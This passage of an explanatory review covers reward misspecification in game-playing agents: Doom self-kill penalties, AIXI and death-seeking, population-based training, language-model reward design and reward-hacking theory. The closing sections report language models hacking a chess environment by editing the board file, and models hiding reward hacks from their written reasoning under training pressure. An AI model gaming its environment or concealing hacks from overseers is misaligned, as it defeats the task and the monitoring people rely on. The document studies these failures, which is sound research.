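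The same thing happened in Pong, where the researchers penalised the agent for moving its paddle too close to the bottom of the screen. They traced these lapses to forgetting. Once an agent learns to avoid a mistake, it stops experiencing the penalty, and further training gradually overwrites what it learned. The rate of attempted mistakes dropped only when the researchers switched learning off. An agent may therefore keep dying even after dying no longer increases its reward.

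This is the best documented of the three cases because Saunders and colleagues describe their own agents and provide videos. They don't report how many points the repeated section was worth, so the size of the incentive is unknown. For the trick, they cite an earlier paper by Bellemare and colleagues. That paper lists Road Runner among eight games where simple exploration is enough to find a way to score without pursuing the game's stated objective, but it doesn't mention the deaths.

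### Death as missing probability

Martin, Everitt and Hutter proved in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that adding a constant to every reward can switch an ideal agent from avoiding death to seeking it, or the reverse. They studied AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfect learner, which no real computer could run. (Frank Hutter, who worked on the Q*bert agent, is a different person.) AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

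At each step, AIXI assigns a probability to every observation and reward that might come next. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, because some of the programs it considers never produce another output and no general method can identify them all. Earlier work had treated the shortfall as a technicality. Martin and colleagues interpret it as the probability that the agent dies:

probability of death = 1 − sum of the probabilities of everything the agent might observe next

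If an action leads to one observation with probability 0.6 and to another with probability 0.3, the agent has a 0.1 chance of dying. Death here means that the agent receives no further observations. Since it chooses each action in response to what it has observed so far, it can't act again either.

The expected reward is the sum of the rewards for each possible observation, weighted by probability, so the missing probability adds nothing. Martin and colleagues proved that the agent therefore behaves exactly as if death led to a state it could never leave, with a reward of zero at every step. This zero follows from how the model calculates expected reward, so nobody has to choose it.

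An agent that already knows its environment will not take an action that is certain to kill it if its rewards are never negative and some action offers a positive expected return. If all its rewards are negative, it will take a fatal action as soon as one is available, because the zero return from dying is the best it can get.

### Adding a constant to every reward

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that an agent averages 0.3 per step, with γ at 0.99. Subtracting 1 from every reward leaves the differences between them unchanged, but it reverses the choice between life and death:

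| Rewards | Return from living on | Return from dying now |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | 30 | 0 |
| Between −1 and 0 | −70 | 0 |
| Between −1 and 0, and −1 per step when dead | −70 | −100 |

Adding the 1 back makes the agent in the second row avoid death instead of seeking it. The third row shows another remedy, which is to give death an explicit reward and shift it too. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number doesn't change whether the agent seeks death, because zero stays zero.

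In an ordinary task without death, adding a constant k to every reward raises the return of every policy by k / (1 − γ) and so can't change which is best. If the agent can die, it collects the constant only while it lives. A policy that survives for n steps gains

k × (1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ)

which rewards long lives if k is positive and short ones if k is negative. F1's penalty per action is a constant of this sort, though it had no such effect in fixed-length matches with respawning.

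The theorem of Ng and colleagues gives the exact correction for episodes that end at death. Adding k to every step is the same as using a potential of −k / (1 − γ) in every state, but the theorem requires the final state to have a potential of zero. The agent must therefore receive k / (1 − γ) on the step when it dies. With k at −0.008 and γ at 0.99, that is an extra penalty of 0.8, which equals the discounted total of the later penalties the agent avoids by dying.

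Unlike the agent in these proofs, AIXI has to learn about its environment, and it can't learn from its own death. Suppose it gives equal odds to a safe world and to one that kills it with probability 0.1 at every step. The chance of surviving 20 steps in the dangerous world is 0.9²⁰, or 12%, so if AIXI survives that long, it will put the probability of being there at only 11%. Martin and colleagues proved that its estimated risk of death on the path it actually follows tends to zero, however dangerous the world is. It may still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it. Agents in games don't have this problem, because they die thousands of times in training and learn from each death.

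Martin and colleagues caution that agents people can build may behave differently. They tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safeguard, so that an agent would destroy itself once it could, instead of improving itself further. They acknowledge that such an agent would itself be dangerous and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself would be hard.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites death as one interpretation of the missing probability and follows an approach that includes histories that stop. A designer could then in principle choose a value for a life that ends, instead of leaving the value of death at zero.

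### Agents that stall

The opposite mistake is to reward survival so generously that the agent avoids finishing. If it receives b for every step and W for a win that ends the episode, it does better to stall whenever

b / (1 − γ) > W

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a bonus of 0.02 per step adds up to 2 for an agent that never finishes, twice the value of a win worth 1. A time limit helps by capping the total bonus, but a respawn doesn't help because the agent has no incentive to die.

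An agent can also stall without any bonus if acting is risky enough, as Pommerman agents do when they hide in a corner. A post on a Chinese programming forum, *AI玩「贪吃蛇」竟训练出「摸鱼大师」悟透「摆烂哲学」!!* (2025), describes a similar case in Snake, where the player steers a growing snake towards fruit. The agent gained a point for each fruit and lost one for hitting a wall, and it soon began to circle. Circling scores zero, which is better than going for fruit as long as the snake is more likely to crash than to eat.

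According to the post, the researchers raised the reward for fruit as the snake grew and added small rewards for approaching it. The agent improved until level 50, when the snake became so long that moving was dangerous and the agent went back to circling. The researchers finally gave it a fixed route through every square of the board, which completed the game. The post is a light-hearted retelling without data, so it is only anecdotal evidence.

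Stalling and dying limit the constant from opposite sides. If a win earns W, a death costs D and either one ends the episode, the reward for an otherwise uneventful step has to satisfy

−D × (1 − γ) < reward per step < W × (1 − γ)

An agent that can't yet win should die at once below this range, and an agent that could win should stall above it. With W and D both at 1, the range is −0.01 to 0.01 when γ is 0.99, but only −0.001 to 0.001 when γ is 0.999. F1's −0.008 is inside the first range but well below the second.

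## Letting training set the weights on kills and deaths

Designers who penalize self-kills in a reward have to guess the size of the penalty, and teams that set their weights by hand chose very different values. Several methods reduce the guesswork. Population-based training adjusts the weights while a group of agents learns, and keeps the weights of agents that win matches. Direct Future Prediction, the method behind the Doom agent IntelAct, lets the designer choose the weights after training. More recently, researchers have had language models write or revise the reward.

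### Population-based training

In population-based training, each agent learns from an inner reward, a weighted sum of events such as kills, deaths and pickups, and has its own set of weights. An outer objective, such as the share of matches won, decides which agents and weights survive. The loop runs as follows:

1. The program creates several agents and gives them different weights.
2. Each agent trains on its own inner reward, often in matches against the others.
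3. After a fixed amount of play, the program compares the agents on the outer objective.
4. Weak agents copy the neural networks and the weights of stronger ones.
5. The program randomly raises or lowers some of the weights, and the agents go back to training.

Suppose four agents earn 1 per kill and lose 0.3, 1, 3 and 10 per self-kill, and after some training they win 45%, 60%, 65% and 30% of their matches, respectively. The agent with the penalty of 10 has probably stopped firing. It copies the network of the agent that wins 65%, so it doesn't have to learn the game again. It also copies that agent's penalty of 3, which the program then changes to, say, 3.6.

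The designers still have to choose the events. They usually choose the signs of the weights as well, because the program typically multiplies a weight by a factor such as 0.8 or 1.2, which can't turn a reward into a penalty or change a weight of zero. If the inner reward has no term for self-kills, this kind of search will never add one.

### Doom duels

In *Sample Factory*, Petrenko, Huang and colleagues (2020) used the method to train populations of eight agents for one-on-one duels and deathmatches in Doom. Their inner reward followed the game score, with bonuses for damage dealt and new weapons, and penalties for dying, losing armour and switching weapons too often. They describe this starting reward without giving numerical weights. EnvPool's hand-set defaults cover many of the same events and show where such a search might begin. They subtract 2.25 for a self-kill and 0.75 for being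 killed.

Every five million frames, the program altered the settings of the bottom 70% of the population. Each reward weight had a 15% chance of rising or falling by a factor of 1.2, as did the learning rate and some other training settings. Training lasted 2.5 billion frames, or 500 rounds, so if an agent was in the bottom group 70% of the time, each of its weights would change about 50 times. Six increases about triple a penalty, so the weights could move far from their starting values.

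Petrenko and colleagues give two versions of the copying rule. In the main text, an agent copies the best agent if its win rate is less than half the best agent's. In the appendix, each agent in the worst 30% copies one drawn at random from the best 30%, but in duels it does so only if their win rates differ by at least 0.35. The researchers added this threshold to keep the population diverse.

The agents first trained against the game's built-in bots. They soon won every match, so the win rate could no longer separate good weights from better ones. The outer objective was therefore the total number of kills. The final agents averaged 80.5 points to the bots' 12.6 in deathmatch and 34.7 to 3.6 in duels.

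A second population trained for duels by playing against itself. Its outer objective was 1 for outscoring the opponent and 0 otherwise. Its best agent then played 100 matches against the best agent trained on bots, winning 78, losing 3 and tying 19. Both populations used population-based training, so the result shows the benefit of better opponents, and perhaps of a better outer objective. Petrenko and colleagues instead take it as evidence that population-based training produces more robust agents. They would have needed a population with fixed weights to measure what the changing weights contributed. They also don't report the final weights or the number of self-kills, so readers can't tell what penalty the search settled on.

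Scores for wins alone don't show how often an agent kills itself. andrewzhang505, who trained a duel agent with a later version of the software, reports a mean reward of 0.40 with a spread of 0.49. One would expect these figures if the agent received 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and won 40% of its matches. At that win rate, they would be the same however often the agent blew itself up.

### Capture the Flag

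The duel experiment followed earlier work at DeepMind. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified Quake III Arena. Two teams of two try to carry the other side's flag back to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Players "tag" opponents instead of killing them, and a tagged player returns to their own base after a delay.

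The inner reward had a weight for each of 13 events. Some versions of the agent used the game's own points as fixed weights. In the versions with learned weights, the designers fixed only the sign of each weight and drew its initial size at random between 0.1 and 10.

| Event | Quake's points | Sign of the learned weight |
|---|---|---|
| The agent captures the flag | 6 | + |
| A teammate captures the flag | 5 | + |
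| The agent tags an opponent who has the flag | 2 | + |
| The agent tags any other opponent | 1 | + |
| The agent picks up or returns a flag | 1 | + |
| A teammate picks up or returns a flag | 0 | + |
| An opponent tags the agent, with or without the flag | 0 | − |
| The opponents capture, pick up or return a flag | 0 | − |

A player killed by an opponent loses no points in Quake and no frags in Doom. The learned rewards started with a penalty for such deaths, and the search then adjusted its size.

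The program used training matches to estimate how likely a team of copies of one agent was to beat a team of copies of another. If the difference in their chances was large enough, the weaker agent copied the stronger one's network and reward weights. Each copied reward weight then had a 5% chance of changing by 20% in either direction, and the agent played 1,000 games before the program could alter it again.

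The weights changed considerably over training. The reward for picking up the opponents' flag was large early on but later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture doubled. Agents also defended their own base more towards the end, which fits the higher penalty.

Agents rewarded only for the result of the match learned nothing. Agents that trained against themselves on Quake's points improved but levelled off below strong human players. The full agents surpassed those players, but they also had a more elaborate network and a variety of opponents. A fairer comparison is between two versions that trained in a population with the same simpler network, one on Quake's points and one on learned weights. In a test without opponents, where two teammates fetched flags on unfamiliar maps, the version trained on Quake's points averaged 14 flags per match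 and the version trained on learned weights averaged 23.

This is good evidence that learned weights can improve on a game's own points, at least for flag running. But the test had nobody to tag, so it couldn't show whether the weights on tagging and being tagged were any better. The experiment also doesn't bear on self-kills, because none of the 13 events is a self-kill and the players' only weapon was equivalent to Quake's railgun, which has no explosion.

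### Predicting first and choosing weights later

IntelAct, which won the unknown-map track of the 2016 Doom competition, learned without a reward in the usual sense. Dosovitskiy and Koltun (2016), in *Learning to Act by Predicting the Future*, explain how it worked. For every possible action, a network predicts how much the agent's ammunition, health and frags will have changed 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps later. Training compares the predictions with what actually happened and reduces the squared error. To choose an action, the agent puts the three quantities on a common scale and looks for the highest value of

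g₁ × change in ammunition + g₂ × change in health + g₃ × change in frags

The three weights form the goal vector, which was (0.5, 0.5, 1) in the main experiments. The agent applies these weights to its predictions for 8, 16 and 32 steps ahead and adds up the results, counting the last one double. The furthest prediction is less than four seconds ahead.

Suppose, with invented figures, that firing is expected to change ammunition by −0.1, health by −0.6 and frags by +0.5, while holding fire changes only health, by −0.2. Under the usual goal, firing is worth 0.15 and holding fire −0.1, so the agent fires. If the designer changes the goal to (0, 1, 0), which counts only health, the values become −0.6 and −0.2, so the agent holds fire. The network needs no retraining, but it does receive the goal as an input, because the results of an action depend on what the agent does next.

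Dosovitskiy and Koltun tested this by changing the goal after training. Their agents fought monsters in a maze for up to a minute, so "frags" here means monsters killed. One agent trained with the usual goal throughout. Two others trained with a new random goal in every episode, one with weights between 0 and 1 and the other with weights between −1 and 1. The table gives average frags and, in brackets, average health at the end of an episode.

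| Goal at test time (ammunition, health, frags) | Fixed goal in training | Random goals, 0 to 1 | Random goals, −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 33.6 (97) | 31.5 (97) | 28.9 (94) |
| (0, 0, 1) | 11.5 (−4) | 20.6 (30) | 24.6 (71) |
| (0, 1, 0) | 2.6 (3) | 6.6 (78) | 7.9 (70) |
| (1, 1, −1) | 0.0 (−2) | 0.2 (4) | 0.0 (84) |

The agents trained on random goals did almost as well on the usual goal as the agent trained only on that goal, and they adapted much better to the other goals. Only the agent that had seen negative weights in training could follow the last goal, which was to stay healthy and kill nobody.

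The second row is the most relevant to frag scoring. When the goal was frags alone, all three agents got fewer frags than when they also had to look after their health and ammunition. The agent with the fixed goal usually ran out of both and died. This must be partly because it had never seen such a goal, since the drop was smaller for the agents with more varied training. The short horizon is probably another reason. An agent that looks less than four seconds ahead doesn't foresee the frags it will miss by dying, so it needs a weight on health to represent the value of staying alive.

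In a related experiment on mazes with varied wall textures, an agent that predicted health, ammunition and frags averaged 22.6 frags, compared with 10.3 for one that predicted only frags. Dosovitskiy and Koltun conclude that richer feedback improves training. But an agent that predicts only frags can't pursue health or ammunition, so the two agents differed in their goals as well as their feedback.

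IntelAct did not predict self-kills, although they made up about half of its deaths in the competition. A designer could add them as a fourth predicted quantity, computed by subtracting ViZDoom's frag count from its kill count. The designer would still have to choose a penalty for self-kills, but could first run one trained network in test matches under a range of penalties and measure how many frags it gives up for each self-kill it avoids.

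### Rewards from a language model

In *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games*, Afonso, Leite and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's o3 language model to adjust the reward weights in a racing game. The reward had components for speed, leaving the road, position across the road and following a set line. The model received a description of the task and the goal of driving fast without leaving the track. It proposed weights, an agent trained on them to convergence, and the model then received summary statistics and proposed new weights. A human expert also adjusted the weights, using the same summaries. The table shows the share of test runs in which the car completed a lap.

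| Round | Language model | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.4% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 73.6% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 | 72.4% | 86.8% |
| 4 | 76.8% | 93.6% |
| 5 | 80.4% | 26.0% |

The model's first weights produced a car that left the road in 83% of runs, while the expert's first weights produced one that ran out of time in 94%. Doom designers faced a similar choice between agents that fired constantly and agents that never fired. The model corrected most of the problem after one set of results, while the expert took longer but reached a higher peak. The expert's last change then ruined the agent, which is a reason to keep the best weights found rather than the latest. The comparison covered only one expert and one task, so it can't establish which of the two is generally better at tuning weights.

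Other systems have the language model write the whole reward function as program code, so it can add terms the designers hadn't thought of. An earlier one, Eureka, trains an agent on each candidate reward function and compares the results using a numerical measure of success. For a deathmatch, that measure would probably be the frag count.

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) used no such measure in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*. Their system trains agents on several candidate rewards for the racing game Gran Turismo 7. A second model, which can process video, compares the agents in pairs, and a person comments on the one it ranks highest. The language model then revises that agent's reward based on the comments.

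Training is slow, so the system first discards candidates that disagree with earlier comparisons. It scores each reward by

σ = (2P − N) / N

where N is the number of past comparisons and P is how many of them the reward gets right. A reward that agrees with eight out of ten scores 0.6, and one that agrees with half scores 0, no better than chance. In a deathmatch, this check could reject a reward with a sign error before anyone spent days training on it.

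Ma and colleagues report that the system produced agents competitive with GT Sophy, a superhuman racing agent with a reward that experts had refined over a long time. Both racing studies used language models that are now well behind the best, so the approach could probably do better today.

### Computation

All of these methods except Direct Future Prediction train many agents to find one set of weights.

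| Method | Agents trained | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Capture the Flag | 30 | Two billion steps each, about four years of play; 1,920 games running in parallel |
| Sample Factory duels | 8 | 18 years of play in total, on one 36-core server with four graphics processors |
| Direct Future Prediction | 1 | 50 million steps, 66 days of play; under a day of computing |
| Weights from a language model | 6, one after another | Each trained to convergence |
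| Gran Turismo | Several per round | About two days per agent, then ten days for the final one |

The Gran Turismo figures are based on GT Sophy's training time, which is ten days on one high-end graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles. Each agent in the search trained for a fifth as long, or two days, so five rounds of four agents would take 40 days on this equipment before the final training run.

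Afonso and colleagues criticise population-based training as wasteful because it discards the results of earlier reward weights, whereas their language model is given the full history. But population-based training keeps the networks, while their method starts a new agent in every round. For a game that takes billions of frames to learn, six complete training runs could take as much compute as a small population.

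The effects of small differences in weights are also hard to detect. It takes about 400 matches to distinguish an agent that wins 55% of its matches from one that wins half with reasonable confidence. In Sample Factory, five million frames correspond to about 600 four-minute duels, so a single round is barely enough to show an advantage of that size. If a slightly better self-kill penalty adds only one percentage point to the win rate, detecting the improvement would take about 10,000 matches.

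More training can also matter more than better reward weights. Petrenko and colleagues used a simple fixed reward for kills and pickups on the same monster maze as Dosovitskiy and Koltun, but trained for billions of frames instead of 200 million and scored far higher.

### When the outer score is wrong

None of these methods can correct the measure by which it judges agents. Suppose that a program tests two agents in duels against the same opponent, which never kills itself:

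| | Kills | Self-kills | Killed by the opponent | Frag count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless agent | 20 | 2 | 19 | 18 | Loses 18–19 |
| Careful agent | 16 | 0 | 10 | 16 | Wins 16–10 |

If the outer objective is the frag count, the careful agent copies the reckless one's weights. The search will discard any sensible penalty for dying in the careful agent's inner reward because the frag count doesn't reflect its benefit. If the outer objective is winning, the reckless agent copies the careful one's weights instead. An objective of kills alone would ignore self-kills as well as other deaths, and even selection by wins would preserve self-kills that deny an opponent the last frag.

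The timing of the comparison matters too. Jaderberg and colleagues list among the limits of their method its greedy selection, which favours whichever agents are ahead at the moment. In Doom, an agent that is still learning to use rockets can have a frag count far below zero, while one that has given up shooting scores zero. A program that compared the two on frags too early would copy the agent that never fires. The result would be the same weapon avoidance that designers have caused by setting penalties for shooting by hand.

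A model that judges footage could detect faults that the scoreboard does not show, such as an agent that needlessly dies for every frag it scores, but only if those faults are visible in the footage. Ma and colleagues supplied video at ten frames a second, along with data on the car's movements. At that rate, a Doom rocket travels 70 map units between frames, so one fired at a wall 60 units away could explode without appearing in any frame.

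## Where these failures fit in research on reward specification

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case of an agent scoring well at the wrong thing. The agent was trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that most people play by trying to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course, but OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets repeatedly, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored 20% more on average than human players. According to OpenAI, completing the course normally can't earn as many points, so further training would not have led the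 agent to finish the race.

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) collected around 60 such cases, which they define as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one case, a robot arm was meant to stack a red block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. In another, people judged whether a simulated hand had grasped an object, and the hand learned to hover between the object and the camera.

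Krakovna and colleagues list the CoastRunners boat as a case of bad shaping, treating the targets as small rewards added along the way. Their diagnosis fits the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell, since a lap of the lagoon returns the boat to where it started with more reward. But OpenAI describes the targets as the game's own scoring system. If so, there was no reward for finishing that better shaping could have preserved, and the fault lay in choosing the score as the reward.

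### Three ways to get a reward wrong

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested nine faulty rewards in four simulated tasks: traffic control, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained each agent on a substitute reward, called a proxy, and measured its performance on the true one. They sorted the proxies into three types, each of which has a counterpart in Doom:

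| Type | How the proxy differs from the true reward | Example from Doom | Proxies that lowered true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | Same considerations, different weights | EnvPool's default, where a self-kill cancels 1.125 kills instead of one | 1 of 4 |
| Ontological | A different measure of the same idea | K/D ratio instead of frags | 3 of 4 |
| Scope | The right measure over too small a domain | A player's own frags in a duel, without the opponent's | 1 of 1 |

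The nine proxies show that a faulty reward often does no visible harm, but they are too few to establish that one type is more dangerous than another.

The traffic experiment shows that the harm can depend on the agent's ability. Cars from a side road had to merge onto a busy highway, and an agent controlled some of them. The true reward favoured short journeys, while the proxy measured the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the side road and never merged.

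An invented example shows why this raises the reward. Suppose twenty cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all 21 slow to 20 metres a second. If it stays put, the others drive at 25, and the average speed is 23.8 even with the stationary car included. Over a kilometre, merging gives every car a journey of 50 seconds. If the car instead waits ten minutes for a gap, the average journey takes 69 seconds, although the average speed was higher during the wait.

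Pan and colleagues labelled 23 agents trained on this proxy, leaving out ambiguous ones, and judged 7 problematic. The change came suddenly as the networks grew. The researchers found four such jumps, which they call phase transitions, among their nine proxies. Because these jumps come with little warning, they also tested programs that compare an agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. On at least one task, each of the three methods did worse than chance or only slightly better.

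A strong correlation between proxy and true reward doesn't guarantee that training on the proxy will improve the true reward. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 test runs for each agent and found it positive in most cases, including several where training on the proxy lowered the true reward. Similarly, kills and frags rank Sun and Zhang's six Doom agents in the same order, but we can't predict from this what an agent trained on kills alone would learn.

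In Riverraid, a shooting game in which the player flies a plane over a river, one proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive and penalised it for shooting, while the true reward was the game's score. More capable agents scored higher on both measures, because the game also gives points for passing checkpoints and they survived to pass more of them. The shooting penalty seems harsher than the ammunition penalty that stopped some Doom agents from firing, but an agent that doesn't shoot in a deathmatch has no similar source of points. Some of the Riverraid agents, however, used a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting or moving forward.

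### When two rewards rank policies in opposite orders

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, wanted to know when a designer can train on a proxy without any risk of lowering the true reward. They call a pair of rewards hackable if two policies, π and π′, exist such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. An agent that switches from π to π′ then improves by the first reward and gets worse by the second.

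Their simplest example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms that matter equally. If the designer rewards it for cleaning the attic and the bedroom but forgets the kitchen, the proxy is safe because it never ranks one set of clean rooms above another that is truly better. If the designer rewards only the attic, the proxy ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, even though two clean rooms are better than one. Leaving things out of the reward is harmless only if everything left out matters, in total, no more than any one thing kept in.

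A reward for kills alone leaves out self-kills. Consider two invented policies for a ten-minute match with rocket launchers, one that fires at any visible opponent and one that fires only at opponents outside the blast range of three metres:

| Policy | Kills | Self-kills | Kills only | Kills minus self-kills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires at any range | 20 | 9 | **20** | 11 |
| Fires only beyond three metres | 15 | 1 | 15 | **14** |

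The two rewards rank the policies in opposite orders, so they are a hackable pair. This happens whenever one policy gets more kills than another but its extra self-kills outnumber its extra kills. Here it has 8 extra self-kills and 5 extra kills. Among the nine real agents entered on Track 1 in 2016, three of the 36 pairs also change order when self-kills count. Ivomi had 149 kills to WallDestroyerXxx's 13 but finished 448 frags behind it.

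The frag count fails the same test when the goal is winning, because a reckless duellist who loses 18–19 has more frags than a careful one who wins 16–10.

Skalse and colleagues' main theorem is that almost every proxy, however carefully designed, is hackable once an agent is free to adjust its behaviour by small amounts. Two rewards are then unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return, in which case an agent can learn nothing from it. The theorem applies to any game with a finite number of states and actions, provided the rewards add up step by step, as kills and frags do. The K/D ratio doesn't add up this way, so the theorem doesn't cover it directly.

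An example shows roughly why the theorem holds. Suppose one policy averages 16 kills and 4 self-kills per match, and another averages 12 kills and no self-kills. The first is ahead on kills, but both score 12 frags, so the two rewards don't yet contradict each other. If the first policy stands still in one match out of ten, its averages drop to 14.4 kills and 3.6 self-kills, or 10.8 frags. It still has more kills than the second policy but now has fewer frags, so the two rewards rank the policies in opposite orders. Wherever two rewards differ even in this mild way, a small adjustment of this kind will produce a reversal.

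Skalse and colleagues also proved that considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy doesn't remove the risk of reward hacking. The reward shaping of Ng and colleagues avoids this risk because it doesn't change how policies are ranked.

Skalse and colleagues proved that a useful unhackable proxy always exists when the list of policies is fixed and finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in the conditions for that result. It also proves that on large sets of policies, an agent that plans with an inaccurate model of its world almost inevitably meets similar reversals, even if its reward is right. The difference between finite and unlimited sets matters for how researchers use frags. Organisers who rank nine finished agents by frags are comparing nine policies, while designers who train an agent on the same score let it search through an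 unlimited number.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. A pair can be hackable because of behaviour that no training run would ever find, so hackability does not guarantee that an agent will hack. They advise limiting either the policies available to the agent or how hard it optimises, and checking the result before using it. Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, offers a looser definition based on a set of reference behaviours. An agent pursuing a proxy that makes sense for those behaviours can move beyond them to something worse, so Laidlaw proposes rewarding the agent for staying close to the reference while it pursues the proxy.

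### Sorting the cases

An agent can fail in these games even when its reward is correct. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced small test games with a performance function hidden from the agent. A failure is a specification problem if the reward differs from that function, and a learning problem if the two match.

Doom and Pommerman have no hidden performance function, but a similar test is to compare what the agent earned with what the intended behaviour would have earned under the same reward. If the intended behaviour would have earned less, the reward is at fault. If it would have earned more, the agent failed to learn something, and the cause of that failure still has to be explained.

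| Placement | Cases | Did agents do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecified score | Circling in CoastRunners; dying for extra lives in Q*bert; trapping SimpleAgent beside its own bomb | Yes |
| Misspecified shaping | Getting hurt to collect health under EnvPool's weights; firing away rockets to collect more under F1's | Not reported |
| Misdirected credit | Hiding in Pommerman while opponents blow themselves up; sharing a teammate's win | Yes, though often mixed with other causes |
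| Failed exploration | Giving up bombs in Pommerman; giving up shooting in Doom; the wolf and the boulder; dying on Level 1 of Road Runner | Yes |
| Lack of skill | Most self-kills with rockets in Doom | Yes |

Several of these failures could be classified differently. The Doom agents that gave up shooting did so after their designers added a penalty for it, but whether this was bad shaping depends on the size of the penalty. Under a moderate penalty, firing only at visible enemies would still have earned more than never firing, so the penalty would only have made the better policy harder to find. Gunner's designers got an agent shooting again without changing its reward, which fits this explanation. A large enough penalty would have made even good shots lose more reward than they earned, and the size of Arnold's penalty is unknown.

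Much the same is true of the wolf, whose rewards favoured hunting once it could hunt reasonably well. Road Runner is the hardest to classify, because its score did reward a death. An expert would presumably earn more by going on to Level 2, so failed exploration is the better label. If even an expert gained by dying, the case would belong with Q*bert.

The network that beat SimpleAgent by standing next to it correctly received credit for its opponent's mistake because, unlike an agent hiding in a far corner, it caused that mistake. In Pan and colleagues' terms, the reward had an error of scope, since it covered games against one flawed opponent when the designers wanted an agent that could beat any opponent.

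Self-kills in Doom mainly reflect a lack of skill, since average human players blew themselves up at least as often as the agents did. Some of the agents' self-kills may still come from a penalty that was too small, and a self-kill that denies an opponent the last frag isn't a failure.

How a failure is classified affects how to fix it. Raising the penalty for self-kills makes sense if the old penalty was too low. But if an agent early in training has already almost stopped using the rocket launcher, a higher penalty will probably make it stop entirely.

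### The frag count as the game's own rule

Whether exploiting a frag count is a failure depends on what the agent is for. One can reasonably argue that the count can't be misspecified, because people have played Doom by it since the 1990s and admire players who find unexpected ways to score. Krakovna and colleagues accept part of this argument. They write that when researchers use games to compare learning algorithms, it doesn't matter whether an agent exploits a loophole, and finding one is a good sign. Exploiting a loophole becomes a problem when somebody wants the intended outcome. In a LessWrong discussion of *Specification gaming*, a reader said that we don't want to tell the agent how to do the task, but we do want it done correctly.

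Designers seldom choose a score for its own sake. OpenAI included CoastRunners in a benchmark of racing games because it expected the score to measure racing. The organisers of the Doom competitions used frags to find skilled agents, and they banned crouching when it gave one team a large advantage.

That ban is good evidence that they wanted more than a high score, but it doesn't show that they thought the frag count itself was wrong. They blamed the self-kills on the agents' lack of skill and left the penalty at one frag in 2018, when they could easily have raised it.

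Whether the frag count is misspecified therefore depends on how it is used. It can't be wrong as the rule for deciding who wins a deathmatch, because it defines winning. It is demonstrably wrong as the training reward for a duellist, because it ignores the points an opponent gains. It is a usable but rough measure of skill, and the organisers had to adjust the game to accommodate it.

Appealing to the rules also protects only agents that obey them. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) recounts an experiment in which Palisade Research told language models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program they had no hope of beating. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game's environment in 88% of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the board, and never won normally. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs. Winning is the right objective in chess,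 but the models reached it by going outside the game. A Doom agent that trades its life for a frag stays within the game. The bugs that agents used in Q*bert and Riverraid fall somewhere in between, because no designer meant them as rules but the agents reached them with the ordinary controls.

### Penalties and scores in current language models

Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming, where a model may earn reward by passing the tests without solving the problem. Some recent findings are directly relevant to two difficulties from the games, a penalty attached to a visible symptom and a score that counts the wrong event.

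Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which the reward put pressure on the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Over the run, features of solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while terms related to hacking became 61% rarer in the reasoning. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

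If, for illustration, the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, every 100 hacks at the start would become 126 by the end. Silent hacks would rise from 11 to 46, while open ones would fall from 89 to 80. A developer who counted only the open hacks would see a fall of about 10%, even though the total had risen by about a quarter.

In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that the pressure caused the model to stop mentioning hacks, though it was a single small run. Models can also hide hacks without such pressure. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports that reasoning concealed about 30% of hacks in two Qwen models and nearly all of them in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, although nothing in training rewarded concealment. Models told not to hack started hacking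 later and did it less often, but they didn't stop.

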